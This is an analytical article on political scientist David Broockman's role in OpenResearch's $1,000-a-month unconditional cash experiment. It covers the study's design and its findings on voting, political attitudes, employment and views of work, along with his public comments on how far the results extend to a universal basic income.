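# David Broockman on What the OpenResearch Cash Study Does and Does Not Show

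## What did the study test, and what part did Broockman play in it?

The Unconditional Cash Study was a randomised experiment on the effects of giving regular cash to people with low incomes. From November 2020 to October 2023, it gave 1,000 adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. Both payments were unconditional cash transfers, meaning people could spend the money however they liked and had no duty to work or report. A guaranteed income pays regular unconditional cash to a selected group, usually people on low incomes and often for a fixed period. A universal basic income (UBI) pays it to everyone, normally from the government and with no end date. The study tested a guaranteed income, although press coverage often called it a basic income study.

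David Broockman, an associate professor of political science at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the study's principal investigators. He co-wrote several of its papers and discussed its results publicly in 2024.

### Who ran it and who paid

OpenResearch, the nonprofit behind the study, began in 2015 as YC Research and took its present name in 2020. On its *About us* page, it describes itself as independent of Y Combinator, the start-up investor it was originally named after. Its research director, Elizabeth Rhodes, led the study. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sits on OpenResearch's board.

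In 2016, Altman offered to fund an experiment. He wrote in a blog post that some kind of national payment would probably be needed as technology eliminated jobs and created enormous wealth for others. Ludden (2024) reported for NPR, in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, that Altman wanted to find out beforehand whether people with a regular cheque would "sit around and play video games" or create new things.

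Altman was not the only funder. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) thank the National Science Foundation and private donors in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, and Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* lists OpenAI as well as Altman among OpenResearch's backers. The Hustle's newsletter item *What happened in Sam Altman's basic income study* reports that Altman put up $14 million and raised another $46 million. Those sums are plausible, since three years of payments come to $36 million for the people on $1,000 a month and $3.6 million for those on $50, not counting other costs such as interviewers' pay. But the same item puts participants' incomes below $28,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with an average household income of almost $30,000, so its figures are best treated as rough.

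OpenResearch also took advice from people who disagree about the policy. Its advisers include Natalie Foster, co-chair of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for basic income, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, who told Ludden he would rather see bigger tax credits for low-paid workers.

### The design

Two local non-profits made the payments, one in ten counties of north central Texas around Dallas and the other in nine counties of northern Illinois around Chicago. The counties ranged from urban to rural. Participants had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than 300% of the federal poverty line, which rises with household size. Their average household income was about $29,900, so an extra $12,000 a year was an increase of around 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job and 57% had children at home.

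Most participants (87%) joined by answering a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. In a joint interview with Broockman on *Why Is This Happening?*, MSNBC host Chris Hayes's podcast, Rhodes said the team chose this wording to avoid causing harm, so that nobody would sign up on a promise of $1,000 and then lose it in a draw.

The researchers first chose at random whom to invite from the eligible applicants, who numbered about 14,000 by Rhodes's recollection. They required at least a fifth of the sample to be Black, a fifth Hispanic and a fifth non-Hispanic white, and they capped the highest income band, between two and three times the poverty line, at a quarter. Enrolment took a year, from October 2019 to October 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and participants received $50 a month while they waited. Once all 3,000 had enrolled, a second random draw gave each a one-in-three chance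 of the larger payment. The 1,000 selected became the recipient group, and the other 2,000 stayed on $50 a month as the control group.

Since chance alone separated the two groups, any later difference between them that is too big to be luck is an effect of the money. (Strictly, it is an effect of an extra $950 a month, because the control group had its $50.)

Recipients knew from the start when the payments would end. The team telephoned all 1,000 winners to make sure they understood the terms, and the non-profits repeated the three-year limit throughout the final year. The researchers held the last big round of interviews between March and August 2023, some months before the final payment, to avoid interviewing people who were already adjusting to the end of the money. In the study's paper on spending and household finances, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues call the payments a large and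 unexpected but "time-limited" change in income. That limit matters a good deal for anyone who wants to apply the results to a permanent programme.

### A political scientist among economists

Broockman's fellow principal investigators on the statistical side, Alex Bartik, Sarah Miller and Eva Vivalt, all work in economics. He told Hayes he was the group's "token political scientist", though he added that Rhodes has her doctorate in social work. Two other investigators, Sandra Smith and Jessica Wiederspan, directed the qualitative research, in which interviewers talked to 156 participants about every six months.

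Broockman said on *Why Is This Happening?* that the economists already had the questions that interest economists, and that he contributed different ones. He was thinking about how the study would enter a policy debate and what a policymaker would ask on seeing the results. His questions were what people do instead if they work less, what happens to their children, and what happens to their politics when the money arrives.

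Vivalt and colleagues raise the question about time in almost the same words in the employment paper, where they say that decision-makers may want to know whether people spend the hours on something like education or caregiving. The team asked participants to fill in 24-hour diaries on a phone app, on randomly chosen weekdays and weekend days. Recipients worked somewhat less than the control group. We can't tell from a paper with six authors who first wanted the diaries, and the economists may well have asked for them without prompting. The political questions are more clearly in Broockman's field. He is a co-author of *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), which found no effect on political participation and little change in political preferences.

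He also co-wrote the employment, health and household-finance papers, so when he comments on those subjects he is discussing his own work, even where the subject is outside his discipline.

### Keeping the two groups comparable

The study spent $3.6 million paying people in the control group $50 a month so that they would keep answering surveys. The transcript of the Hayes interview has no speaker labels, but the conversation suggests that Broockman gave this explanation. A control group that gets nothing tends to stop answering, which had troubled other studies of basic income and older experiments with a negative income tax, a scheme that tops up low earnings through the tax system. The people who stop answering are not a random selection, so uneven dropout would undo the similarity that the draw had created between the two groups. If those whose lives are going worst stop first, for example,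 the remaining control group looks better off than it should, and the cash looks less useful than it was.

The months on $50 before the second draw served the same purpose. The researchers expected the most people to drop out early on, so they let that happen before the draw and balanced the two groups on how reliably people had taken part up to then.

Response rates were very high for a study of this length. Interviewers from the University of Michigan reached 97% of participants about 18 months into the payments and 96% about a year later. Vivalt and colleagues say the $50 "likely" played an important role. They are right to be cautious, because every group received it. To keep people in the study, the team also paid $50 to $100 for each long interview and sent the money as soon as a survey was finished. It recorded contact details for two friends or relatives of every participant and mailed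 reminder cards that looked handwritten.

Dropout still differed between the groups, by 1.7 percentage points at the first of those two interviews and 3.2 at the second. If the control group lost more people, as one would expect, a 3.2-point gap with 4% missing overall means that about 5% of the control group had dropped out, against about 2% of recipients. That difference is small, and the researchers also publish estimates that allow for the largest effect the missing people could have had on the results. The 96% figure does not apply to every source of data. In the phone diaries, the gap averaged 6%. For official earnings records, 87.5% of participants gave consent, and the researchers could match only a little over 70% of those to a record.

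All this matters more here than in a study with dramatic findings, because many of the results are null, meaning the estimates cannot be distinguished from zero. A null result is informative only if its margin of error is narrow enough to rule out effects large enough to matter, and if uneven dropout has not hidden a real effect. The researchers also registered their main analyses in advance, which limits their ability to pick out favourable outcomes afterwards.

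Broockman's July 2024 thread on social media covers the study's response rates, its blood draws, and a change to a state law. The blood samples gave the health research firmer evidence than people's own reports, because someone with an extra $1,000 a month may feel healthier, or say she is, without any change in her body.

Many participants relied on public benefits that shrink or stop as income rises. If the state had counted the payments as income, some recipients would have lost food or childcare support, and the study would have measured the effect of $1,000 minus the lost benefits. According to the Hayes interview, the researchers and their partners worked on this problem for years, then had to agree with officials on how to apply the new rules. In Illinois, this work led to a bill, SB 1735, that protected food stamps, cash welfare, childcare assistance, Medicaid (public health insurance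 for people on low incomes) and help with energy bills.

Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. The authors point out that Texan benefits are less generous and harder to qualify for, so people there had less to lose, but the $1,000 may still have been worth slightly less to some of them. To keep people from losing their benefits, the non-profits also turned away anyone on federal disability insurance or in publicly subsidised housing, and anyone whose household received Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. As a result, the study provides little evidence about some of the poorest Americans.

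### What the money did

Recipients spent most of the money, largely on ordinary things. Rhodes told Hayes that spending rose most on basic needs such as rent, transport and food, and that the team saw no rise in spending on drugs or alcohol. Ludden reported that the largest increase was in help to family and friends; the two accounts may differ because one uses dollars and the other proportions. Some people who had been sharing a home with others moved into homes of their own. Recipients were more likely to be able to meet an unexpected bill from cash or savings, but they also had more unexpected bills, partly because some had bought cars that then broke down. Stress and food insecurity fell sharply in the first year, but the improvement then faded, for reasons the researchers have not established. Measures of general well-being were also higher in year one and level with the control group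 in years two and three. The health results were mostly flat. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in the health paper of the *Unconditional Cash Study*, found precise null effects on self-reported access to care, physical activity, sleep and several measures of preventive care, and concluded that more targeted programmes may do more to narrow the health gap between rich and poor. Rhodes told Hayes that averages can hide differences between recipients, since the money made a big difference to some people and was not enough for others.

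### Broockman's public statements

His own comments on the study, as distinct from the papers he signed with others, are few:

- **July 2024:** a social media thread, in the month when OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study Documentation* page dates the first employment and health papers.
- **December 2024:** a second thread, in the month of the paper on political attitudes.
- **December 2024:** remarks in a Business Insider article.
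- **24 December 2024:** the joint interview with Rhodes on Hayes's podcast, under the title *What Happens When Americans Get $1,000 a Month Unconditional Cash Transfers?* (2024).

No public statement by Broockman on the study was found from 2025 or 2026. OpenResearch posted a paper on parenting and children in July 2025, and Broockman and his co-authors issued a revised version of the employment paper in January 2026.

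## Did the money change recipients' politics as either side expected?

The money mostly did not change recipients' politics. They received an extra $950 a month for three years, but voted at about the same rate as the control group and held much the same opinions on taxes and welfare. They felt slightly warmer towards a range of people, including some politicians, and there is some evidence that they came to value work more. Broockman and his colleagues published these results in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* a month after the 2024 presidential election, when Democrats were arguing over what Broockman, on *Why Is This Happening?*, called "deliverism", the idea that voters will re-elect a government that makes their lives better.

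Broockman had not expected large effects. He told Hayes that he was on team "nothing matters or almost nothing matters", then said he was half joking and did think some things matter a little. His serious point was that researchers who find an effect publicize it, while those who find none often don't write it up. Someone with that outlook may be too ready to accept a null result, which is one reason to check how large an effect the data could have missed.

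### Voting

There were good reasons to expect recipients to vote more. People with higher incomes vote more, and political scientists who favour a "resource" theory of participation think income is part of the cause, because following politics and voting take time and information. Recipients had more money and, since they worked a little less, more free time.

*The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, the researchers' registered plan, uses official records to measure turnout in the 2022 primaries and general election, held about a year and a half to two years into the payments. These records are better evidence than surveys because people can misreport whether they voted, and those who stop answering surveys still appear on the electoral roll. The team also asked participants how closely they followed political news and whether, in the past year, they had signed a petition,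 attended a rally, contacted a politician or given money to a cause. A short quiz asked what job John Roberts, the chief justice, held.

The money did not change recipients' politics. Broockman told Hayes that the turnout estimate was a "pretty precise zero", and the paper's abstract states more exactly that the results "rule out effects equivalent to the observational association between turnout and income".

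To take an invented turnout figure, suppose 40% of the 2,000 people in the control group and 40% of the 1,000 recipients voted. The estimated effect would be zero, but chance could have hidden a small one. The usual 95% margin of error would be about 3.7 percentage points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 3.7-point fall in turnout to a 3.7-point rise. Adjusting for whether people had voted before would narrow that range.

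Suppose that, among Americans in general, people with an extra $12,000 a year are six points more likely to vote. If income caused the whole gap, about 46% of recipients should have voted. The experiment rules out an effect that large, because six points is well outside the margin. But if income caused only half the gap, and upbringing and education caused the rest, the expected rise would be three points, which the experiment could not exclude.

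The study rules out the possibility that money explains the whole correlation, but money may still have a smaller effect. Broockman said on the podcast that if the ordinary relationship "were all causal", the researchers could reject an effect that big.

He thinks the rest of the correlation exists because the same upbringing and early opportunities lead people both to earn more and to vote. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it directly. Everyone in it was at least 21 at enrolment, so it measured how extra money affects adults' voting over a few years, not the effect of growing up with more money.

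Other studies have found that cash raises turnout. James, Rivera and Smith (2022), in *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout*, studied the annual dividend that Alaska pays its residents from oil wealth. They estimated that a 10% increase in the dividend, about $180, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, with the effect concentrated among young people, poor people and racial minorities. OpenResearch's recipients got nearly 67 times that amount each year. If every $180 had the same effect, their turnout would have risen by an impossible 93 points, so the effect in Alaska must depend on something besides the amount of money.

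Broockman thinks the results differ because Alaskans' money comes from the government, which gives them a sense of having a stake in it. The timing could matter as well. Alaskans get their cheque about a month before election day, whereas OpenResearch's recipients had been getting theirs every month for two years by November 2022. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because a study of 3,000 people could miss a rise as small as 1.4 points.

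The interviews fit the null result. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, almost all recipients said the cash had not changed their political participation. Those who had become more active tended to give other reasons. One woman, for example, had made a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic and started going to events with her. People in both groups who avoided politics most often blamed its divisiveness, their disillusionment with it, or a lack of knowledge or mental energy. One recipient had decided that "my personal peace is more important" than what was going on outside. An extra $1,000 a month might give people time to read the news, but it does little to reduce an aversion to politics.

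### Warmer feelings

The clearest change was in how people rated others on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Participants rated the two parties, the president, their governor and mayor, and four racial or ethnic groups. Broockman told Hayes that recipients were one to three points more positive "basically any time" the team asked such a question, but the abstract mentions only "some politicians". For racial groups, OpenResearch puts the increase at about two points, both for recipients' own group and for others.

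Broockman interprets this as mood misattribution, in which people whose lives are going better feel warmer towards others who had nothing to do with the improvement. The researchers had this idea about incumbent politicians before they saw the data, and their plan cited earlier research suggesting that happier voters view incumbents more favourably, even when the incumbents did nothing to make them happier. For racial groups, the researchers listed the questions in the plan but didn't predict a direction, so the explanation for those results came afterwards.

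A better mood is a reasonable explanation for the warmth, but two findings don't fit it easily. Recipients' general well-being was higher than the control group's only in the first year, so warmth that came from a better mood should have faded on roughly the same schedule. Neither the abstract nor OpenResearch's summary gives the thermometer results year by year. Recipients' warmth towards their governor also rose more in Illinois than in Texas, and more under Democratic governors than Republican ones, though a good mood should help any governor. The gap may be due to chance, or a good mood may help politicians more when people already somewhat like them. OpenResearch itself says it is "not entirely clear" why ratings of governors rose.

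People who are getting $1,000 a month may also give kinder answers on a survey connected with the money. Broockman raised a similar possibility about the questions on work, where he thought recipients might want to signal that they wouldn't misuse the cash.

The changes of one to three points were on a scale of feeling, and moving a voter's rating of the governor from 52 to 54 will rarely change her vote. During the podcast someone, apparently Hayes, objected that one to three points "is an election", but that would apply to points of vote share. By Broockman's account, recipients also warmed to both parties, which would give a candidate little advantage over his opponent. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. Neither that gap nor party loyalty changed.

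### Taxes, welfare and cash

The researchers had no firm prediction about redistribution. They wrote in their plan that people who escape poverty might support redistribution more and worry more about inequality, but that others might expect the reverse because people with higher incomes tend to be more economically conservative. The survey measured whether participants agreed with raising taxes on incomes above $250,000, the federal government reducing income differences, a government guarantee of a job, and spending more on the poor and unemployed "even if this would raise my taxes".

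"That stuff doesn't change much," Broockman told Hayes. He singled out one possible exception, a slight conservative shift on Medicaid work requirements. Overall, the estimates were again distinguishable from the ordinary correlation between income and conservatism, meaning that recipients did not move as far right as their extra income would suggest.

Much of the theory about why richer people oppose redistribution rests on self-interest, because they pay more tax and so want taxes lower. The researchers write in the plan that the experiment does not clearly test this theory, since the payments were tax-free. Recipients became better off without gaining a new reason to oppose taxes, and those who cut their hours may have had slightly less reason than before. The experiment can test whether having more money changes people's economic views in some other way, and the researchers found little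 sign that it does. A pay rise that moves someone into a higher tax bracket might have a different effect. The researchers also cite a 2006 study of lottery winners by Doherty, Gerber and Green, who found that winners changed their minds about the estate tax, which had become very relevant to them, but hardly at all about other economic questions.

The survey asked about same-sex marriage, abortion and immigration, and Broockman said that "if you squint", recipients may have become a little more liberal on these social issues. He believes that voters generally put less weight on economic questions and more on values as they get richer, but he said the evidence here was not "a slam dunk".

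The study offers limited evidence on whether three years of cash payments made recipients want them for everyone. Broockman told Hayes that views of government transfer programmes did not change on average, but that the direct question of whether cash payments should be a policy came up in the interviews and not in the quantitative data. The randomised comparison therefore covers attitudes to redistribution and welfare in general, but not support for giving everyone cash.

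Rhodes, who was closer to the interviews, said no participant called the money bad for them. Participants disagreed when asked whether everyone should get it. Among the policies they thought would help them most, she ranked cash "up there" but below making healthcare, education and housing affordable. She said they wanted to make ends meet through their own work, not a handout.

Many of the doubts were about other people. Some recipients felt they had been at the right point in their lives to use the money well and might not have been five years earlier. Rhodes said others would cite a particular person they knew who would misuse it. Broockman noticed in the transcripts that people credited their own work ethic for what they had done with the cash and thought others would not have managed the same. The study's spending data give little support to this suspicion, but each recipient knew only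 how she had spent her own money and was perhaps thinking of someone she knew.

Some also did not trust the government to run such a programme properly. Broockman thought this was a deep problem for Democrats, because these people would benefit from the programme and had been happy to take the money from a private source. Neither he nor Rhodes said how many interviewees felt this way, so their remarks do not show that most recipients opposed a public version.

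### His reply to both camps

In December 2024, Broockman pointed out that the results disappoint both sides of the basic income debate. Recipients neither came to support much more redistribution, which liberals might hope for and conservatives might fear, nor became economically conservative, which some conservatives might hope for.

The first half of that reply is well supported. On a yes-or-no question, groups of this size give a margin of error of just under four percentage points, so a surge of support for redistribution would have been hard to miss, though a shift of a point or two could easily have been missed. The second half needs the caveat about tax, because recipients got untaxed money that they did not earn. That doesn't test the more sensible form of the conservative hope, which is that people who earn more and pay more tax will come to see the case for lower taxes and a smaller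 state.

Broockman also suggested that the lack of political effect might make a cash programme more politically viable. If Republicans believe that monthly payments would create a bloc of voters who are loyal to Democrats and want more payments, they have a partisan motive to block them. Evidence that no such bloc appears should weaken that motive.

This is best taken as a conjecture, because it doesn't follow from the data. The study measured recipients' opinions. Whether a programme passes depends on legislators and on the much larger number of voters who would help pay for it, and the study didn't test whether hearing about these results would change anyone's mind. One could just as easily argue the opposite, that a benefit that leaves its recipients no more likely to vote and no keener on redistribution has few defenders when a later government wants to cut it.

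The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with Broockman's own explanation of the turnout result. He thinks government benefits can mobilise people in a way that this private money did not. If he is right, a public programme might well produce the political effects that were missing here, and the study should not reassure a Republican who fears a new bloc of Democratic voters.

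## Does he think the study shows that cash discourages work?

Broockman accepts that the money led people to work a little less, but he doesn't say it put them off work. On *Why Is This Happening?* in December 2024, he said that recipients "worked a little bit less" and had more free time, and then described evidence that they had come to value work more. He and his co-authors have since revised the employment paper, and their estimate of the fall in employment has doubled.

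### How much less people worked

Vivalt and colleagues published their first estimates in July 2024 and revised them in September 2025 and January 2026. The income figures exclude the cash payments.

| Effect of the payments | July 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer | 1 to 2 fewer | 1 to 2 fewer |
| Share of people with a job | 2.0 points lower | 3.9 points lower | 4.1 points lower |
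| Individual income per year | $1,500 lower | $1,800 lower | $1,800 lower |
| Individual income lost per dollar given | at least 12 cents | about 16 cents | about 16 cents |
| Household income lost per dollar given | at least 21 cents | about 29 cents | about 28 cents |

The hours figure barely changed between versions, but the employment figure changed more, probably because the revised estimate combines survey answers with the payroll records that employers send to state unemployment insurance agencies. The surveys alone still show a fall of 2.3 points, close to the original figure, while the payroll records alone show a fall of 6.6 points. Those records miss some contract and gig work, so part of the gap could come from recipients moving into such jobs, but the researchers looked for that shift and did not find it.

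On the combined measure, about 59% of recipients had a job, compared with about 63% of the control group. The margin of error runs from a drop of just under one percentage point to a drop of more than seven, so it is reasonably certain that the cash reduced employment, but not by how much.

Households lost more income than individual recipients because partners also cut their hours, by about as much as the recipients did. But the household figure of 28 cents per dollar is less certain than it looks, because it depends on an adjustment. When asked for a single total, recipients reported household income $4,300 a year below the control group's. The researchers had found that single totals exaggerated the fall in individual income, so they reduced their estimate of the household loss in the same proportion, to $3,200. Without that adjustment, the loss would be about 38 cents per dollar.

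Vivalt and colleagues attribute most of the average drop of an hour or two a week to people not having a job at all, rather than to workers shortening their week. In particular, they attribute it to people leaving their main job, not a second or third one. Workers in the control group averaged about 41 hours a week, so even the lower survey estimate, 2.3 fewer workers in every 100, accounts for about 0.9 hours of the 1.3-hour drop.

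This complicates Rhodes's claim to Hayes that people "were not dropping out of the labor force" but were taking longer to find a job or working "a little less". She was right about the longer searches. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. Recipients were also more likely to have applied for a job recently, though they sent fewer applications, and someone who is between jobs and looking for one is still in the labour force. But most recipients didn't change their hours much, while a few were out of work for longer, so "a little less" describes the average better than it describes individual recipients.

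The gap in employment and earnings widened over the second and third years, then seemed to narrow as the last payment approached and recipients searched harder for jobs. In payroll records from after the payments stopped, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that three years of cash would make people less inclined to work after it ended, but the records cover only about 1,900 people, so a real gap could easily remain.

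### What they did instead

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. The phone diaries rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement.

The money did not lead to better jobs either, as it might have by letting people hold out for work that suited them. The researchers asked employed participants 35 questions about pay, benefits, stability and daily life at work, and found no improvement on the combined measure. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower among recipients, and the margin of error excludes a rise of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they did not start significantly more businesses. Those they did start were small, such as a vending machine one participant bought for an apartment block. There was no significant effect on education overall.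 People in their twenties cut back on work more than people in their thirties and may have studied more, which would be a more encouraging explanation than leisure, but the researchers present the age comparison as exploratory and the education estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

The fall in work would not have surprised economists. Before the results came out, the team asked researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict them. The researchers predicted the effect on work fairly accurately but were too optimistic about wages and education.

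In the January 2026 revision, Broockman and his five co-authors conclude that their results "provide support for both sides of this debate". They say sceptics can cite the lost earnings, the partners who also worked less, and the lack of better jobs or more education to make up for it. Supporters can cite the interest in entrepreneurship, the possibility that younger recipients are studying, and recipients' choice to use part of the money for time off, which suggests they value it highly. This is a joint statement, and no source found shows how Broockman himself weighs the two sides.

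The study gives sceptics measured effects, though, while supporters have only intentions, a possible effect in one age group and an argument about values, that a poor person's free time should count as a benefit. That argument may well be right, but one could have made it before the experiment. The supporters have a better empirical point about cost. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the fall in work costs the government only about 4 cents in lost tax per dollar given, because people on these incomes pay little tax on an extra dollar of earnings. That estimate largely answers the worry that reduced work would make a programme ruinously more expensive.

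### Valuing work more while doing less of it

In the survey on political attitudes, participants said whether they saw work as a duty towards society and whether people should have to work if they don't want to. Recipients gave somewhat more pro-work answers than the control group. They also seemed a little more favourable to work requirements for Medicaid, rules that make people work to keep their health cover. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* describes all this as "some evidence" in its abstract. Broockman told Hayes the Medicaid result went against what he would have expected.

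One of the two interpretations Broockman offered is that recipients' views did not really change, and that they wanted to show the interviewer they were not the sort of person who would misuse the money. This is the only explanation he spells out in his thread of 2 December 2024, though he says there are a few.

Broockman's other interpretation is that the money changed how people explained their own lives. Someone who gets $1,000 a month, finishes a course and finds a job may credit her own effort and conclude that hard work is rewarded. He compared this to inflation under Biden, when people tended to credit themselves for pay rises and blame the government for higher prices, although the two were closely connected. He said the pattern seemed to appear especially among people who got jobs during the study.

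That last detail is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the draw did not make recipients who later found work comparable with those who didn't. People who already liked working were presumably more likely to find a job.

The employment results give some indirect support to the idea that recipients wanted to look respectable. If they were changing their answers to seem hard-working, they might also overstate how much they worked, and the surveys would then show a smaller fall in employment than the payroll records. The surveys do show a smaller fall, of 2.3 points compared with 6.6 in the payroll records. This is far from proof, because the two sources cover different jobs and different sets of participants, and the gap could partly be chance. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that stigma might also affect how people report their health. Recipients were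 4.2 points more likely to report a condition that limited the work they could do, and one of several possible explanations is that people who aren't working may come to think of themselves as disabled because it carries less stigma. Another is that recipients saw doctors more often and so received more diagnoses. By the final interviews the difference was no longer significant.

If recipients were managing their image, the finding shows that Americans expect to be judged for taking cash, but very little about whether cash changes their values. If they were crediting themselves, the change is real, but it isn't obviously good news for supporters of basic income, given the interviewees' doubts about how others would use the money. A follow-up well after the payments end could help separate these explanations, because the urge to justify oneself should fade by then, while a changed belief about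 effort might last.

Under either interpretation, valuing work more doesn't contradict doing less of it. A person can believe firmly in work and still take an extra month to find a job she likes. Broockman also pointed out that the two results may come from different people, though he said the researchers couldn't tell whether they did.

He told Hayes, "I don't want to overstate the strength of that finding," and called the apparent effect on Medicaid work requirements "not super clear". His caution is warranted because the team asked a great many political questions and nearly all the answers stayed the same, so a slight change in one may be due to chance.

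### Does this answer the main objection to basic income?

Business Insider's December 2024 headline went further than Broockman did by presenting the finding about work as a challenge to one of the main arguments against basic income. Whether that is right depends on which argument the headline refers to.

Some opponents say that free money makes people stop believing they ought to work. The survey answers are evidence against that, but only weak evidence if recipients were partly trying to make a good impression. The more common objection is that people will work less. The experiment supports that objection, and what people did is better evidence than what they told an interviewer about the importance of work. An accurate headline would have said that recipients worked a bit less but their opinion of work did not fall.

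The results do contradict the crudest version of the objection, that people given cash quit en masse. Of those who would have had a job without the payments, roughly fifteen in sixteen still had one.

### How others used the results

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman-Funded Study Finds UBI Won't Save Us From AI*, published when the first papers came out in 2024, took them to show that basic income could "never act as a replacement for a job". The article is right that recipients did not move into better jobs, and it quotes the employment paper accurately on this. But the experiment did not test whether basic income could replace a job, because it paid $12,000 a year, far less than most full-time wages, to people who could still look for work and knew the money would end. Nothing Broockman said in the interview or in his December thread supports a conclusion about mass unemployment in either direction.

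Damon Jones, a public policy professor at the University of Chicago, told the libertarian magazine Reason (2024) that free time is good and that recipients used some of the money to buy it. He said the results are bad only if you want people on low incomes to be doing something else, such as working. In the last line of the employment paper, Broockman and his co-authors similarly ask policymakers to bear in mind how highly recipients value time away from work. The argument has continued despite fairly clear data because people who accept the same numbers can still disagree about whether working less is good, and taxpayers who fund the time off may see it differently from recipients.

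Supporters complained about the coverage. In September 2024 Jesús Gerena, who runs UpTogether, a non-profit that gives cash to families, argued in Fortune's *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* that people had drawn the wrong lessons from the study. The complaint is fair when applied to headlines like Gizmodo's, and the "both sides" conclusion supports it. It would not be fair to someone who simply cites the fall in employment, which the researchers now estimate at twice the figure available when Gerena wrote.

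Supporters can also point to other trials that found no effect on work. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in a review for the American Enterprise Institute, counted 35 randomised trials among the guaranteed-income pilots they examined, 30 of which report employment results. Vivalt and colleagues discuss one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for about nine months and found no significant change in employment or hours, but its payments totalled a tenth of what OpenResearch's recipients got. Baby's First Years, which pays low-income mothers $333 a month for six years, is harder to dismiss as too small, and its evaluators also found no effect on mothers' employment. Yet when Vivalt and colleagues used that study's estimates to calculate the earnings lost per dollar, the result was similar to their own. One trial can report "no effect" and another "a moderate effect" even when people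 in both responded to the money in much the same way, because a smaller payment produces a smaller change, which is harder to detect.

No reply by Broockman to any of these writers was found. His remarks fit equally badly with the claim that cash makes people give up on work and the claim that it has no effect on how much they work. They also give little support for citing recipients' apparent support for Medicaid work requirements as a reason to impose them, since he was least sure of that result.

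## How far does he think the results apply to a permanent, universal income?

Broockman does not seem to have given an overall answer to this question in public. A UBI would differ from the study in who funds it, how long the payments last and how many people receive them, and the payments might be larger. He has discussed funding at length and answered a direct question about larger payments. He seems to have said almost nothing about duration and scale outside the papers he co-wrote, apart from one aside about inflation.

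### Who pays

The study's money came from non-profits, and Broockman told Hayes the team had verified that recipients knew the government had nothing to do with it. He thinks this makes the study unusual. When people lose a job in a recession or get a cheque from the state, their income changes, but they also have a government to blame or thank, so researchers can't easily tell which of the two caused any change in their politics. The experiment changed people's income without giving them a government to thank, and it had little effect on their politics. Several studies of government benefits have found larger effects, so Broockman infers that it matters a great deal whether people know the government is behind a benefit.

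Political scientists call this traceability, meaning how easily people can connect a change in their lives to a government action. Broockman's main example on *Why Is This Happening?* was a study of the New Deal by the political scientist Brian Hamel, which OpenResearch also cites. In the 1930s, the Works Progress Administration (WPA) hired people directly, so they knew they worked for the government. The Public Works Administration (PWA) paid for jobs in private firms, where the government's role was harder to see. By Broockman's account, Hamel found that the WPA increased support for the Democrats, who had created both programmes, and that the PWA had no effect.

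Besides Alaska's dividend, he cited Oregon's lottery for access to Medicaid, which also raised voter turnout. He suggested that the same sense of having a stake in government may help explain why richer people vote more, since they get benefits such as the tax deduction for mortgage interest.

These examples vary in strength. Federal law requires the offices that handle Medicaid applications to offer voter registration, so some of Oregon's lottery winners may have voted because an office offered to register them. The mortgage deduction is the weakest example, because it comes as a smaller tax bill and many homeowners may not think of it as a government benefit.

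More importantly, the argument relies on comparing separate studies of different people. Nobody in the OpenResearch experiment got the same $1,000 from the government, so the experiment could not measure what difference the source makes. Broockman and his co-authors are suitably careful in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, writing only that the contrast helps to clarify which mechanisms are "likely responsible" for the effects of government transfers. A better test would send identical payments to two groups and tell only one of them that the money came from the government.

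If he is right, a government that wants political credit for a payment should make it visible, for instance by sending a regular deposit under its own name instead of adjusting people's tax bills. But Broockman pointed out that people also blame the government for things that aren't really its fault. A UBI would probably need new taxes and might raise some prices, and voters who knew the payment came from Washington would probably blame Washington for those too. Alaska largely avoids this problem because oil pays for the dividend.

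Some recipients also distrusted the idea of a government version. Rhodes told Hayes that part of the study's appeal was how easy it had been. The money arrived on the third Wednesday of every month and nobody had to keep proving that they qualified, which was not what people expected from public benefits. Hayes replied that those programmes are complicated partly because voters, including poor ones, suspect other people of cheating. A UBI would remove much of the paperwork, since a programme that pays everyone doesn't need to check incomes, but it would not remove the suspicion that other people would waste the money.

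There may be survey evidence on this as well as the interviews. The registered plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, lists a question on whether the government should provide every American with a universal basic income, but the team does not appear to have published the result.

### How much

Near the end of the podcast, Hayes compared the recipients to people with three leaks in their roof. Fixing one leak is a real improvement, but two remain, so they aren't as grateful as the government expects. He wondered whether a big enough payment would fix the whole roof, and guessed that at $5,000 a month the effects on health and psychology would suddenly become enormous. He noted that such a trial would cost $180 million.

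Broockman first answered that "we haven't done the $5,000 a month thing". He shared the intuition, because it "just feels like it must be the case", but said that if anything he leaned the other way. One reason was the hedonic treadmill, the idea that people respond strongly to a change in their circumstances and then get used to it. He gave the example of someone who loses a limb, is miserable for six months and then returns to roughly their normal level of happiness. He added that Americans have become much richer over the past century and still have many of the same complaints.

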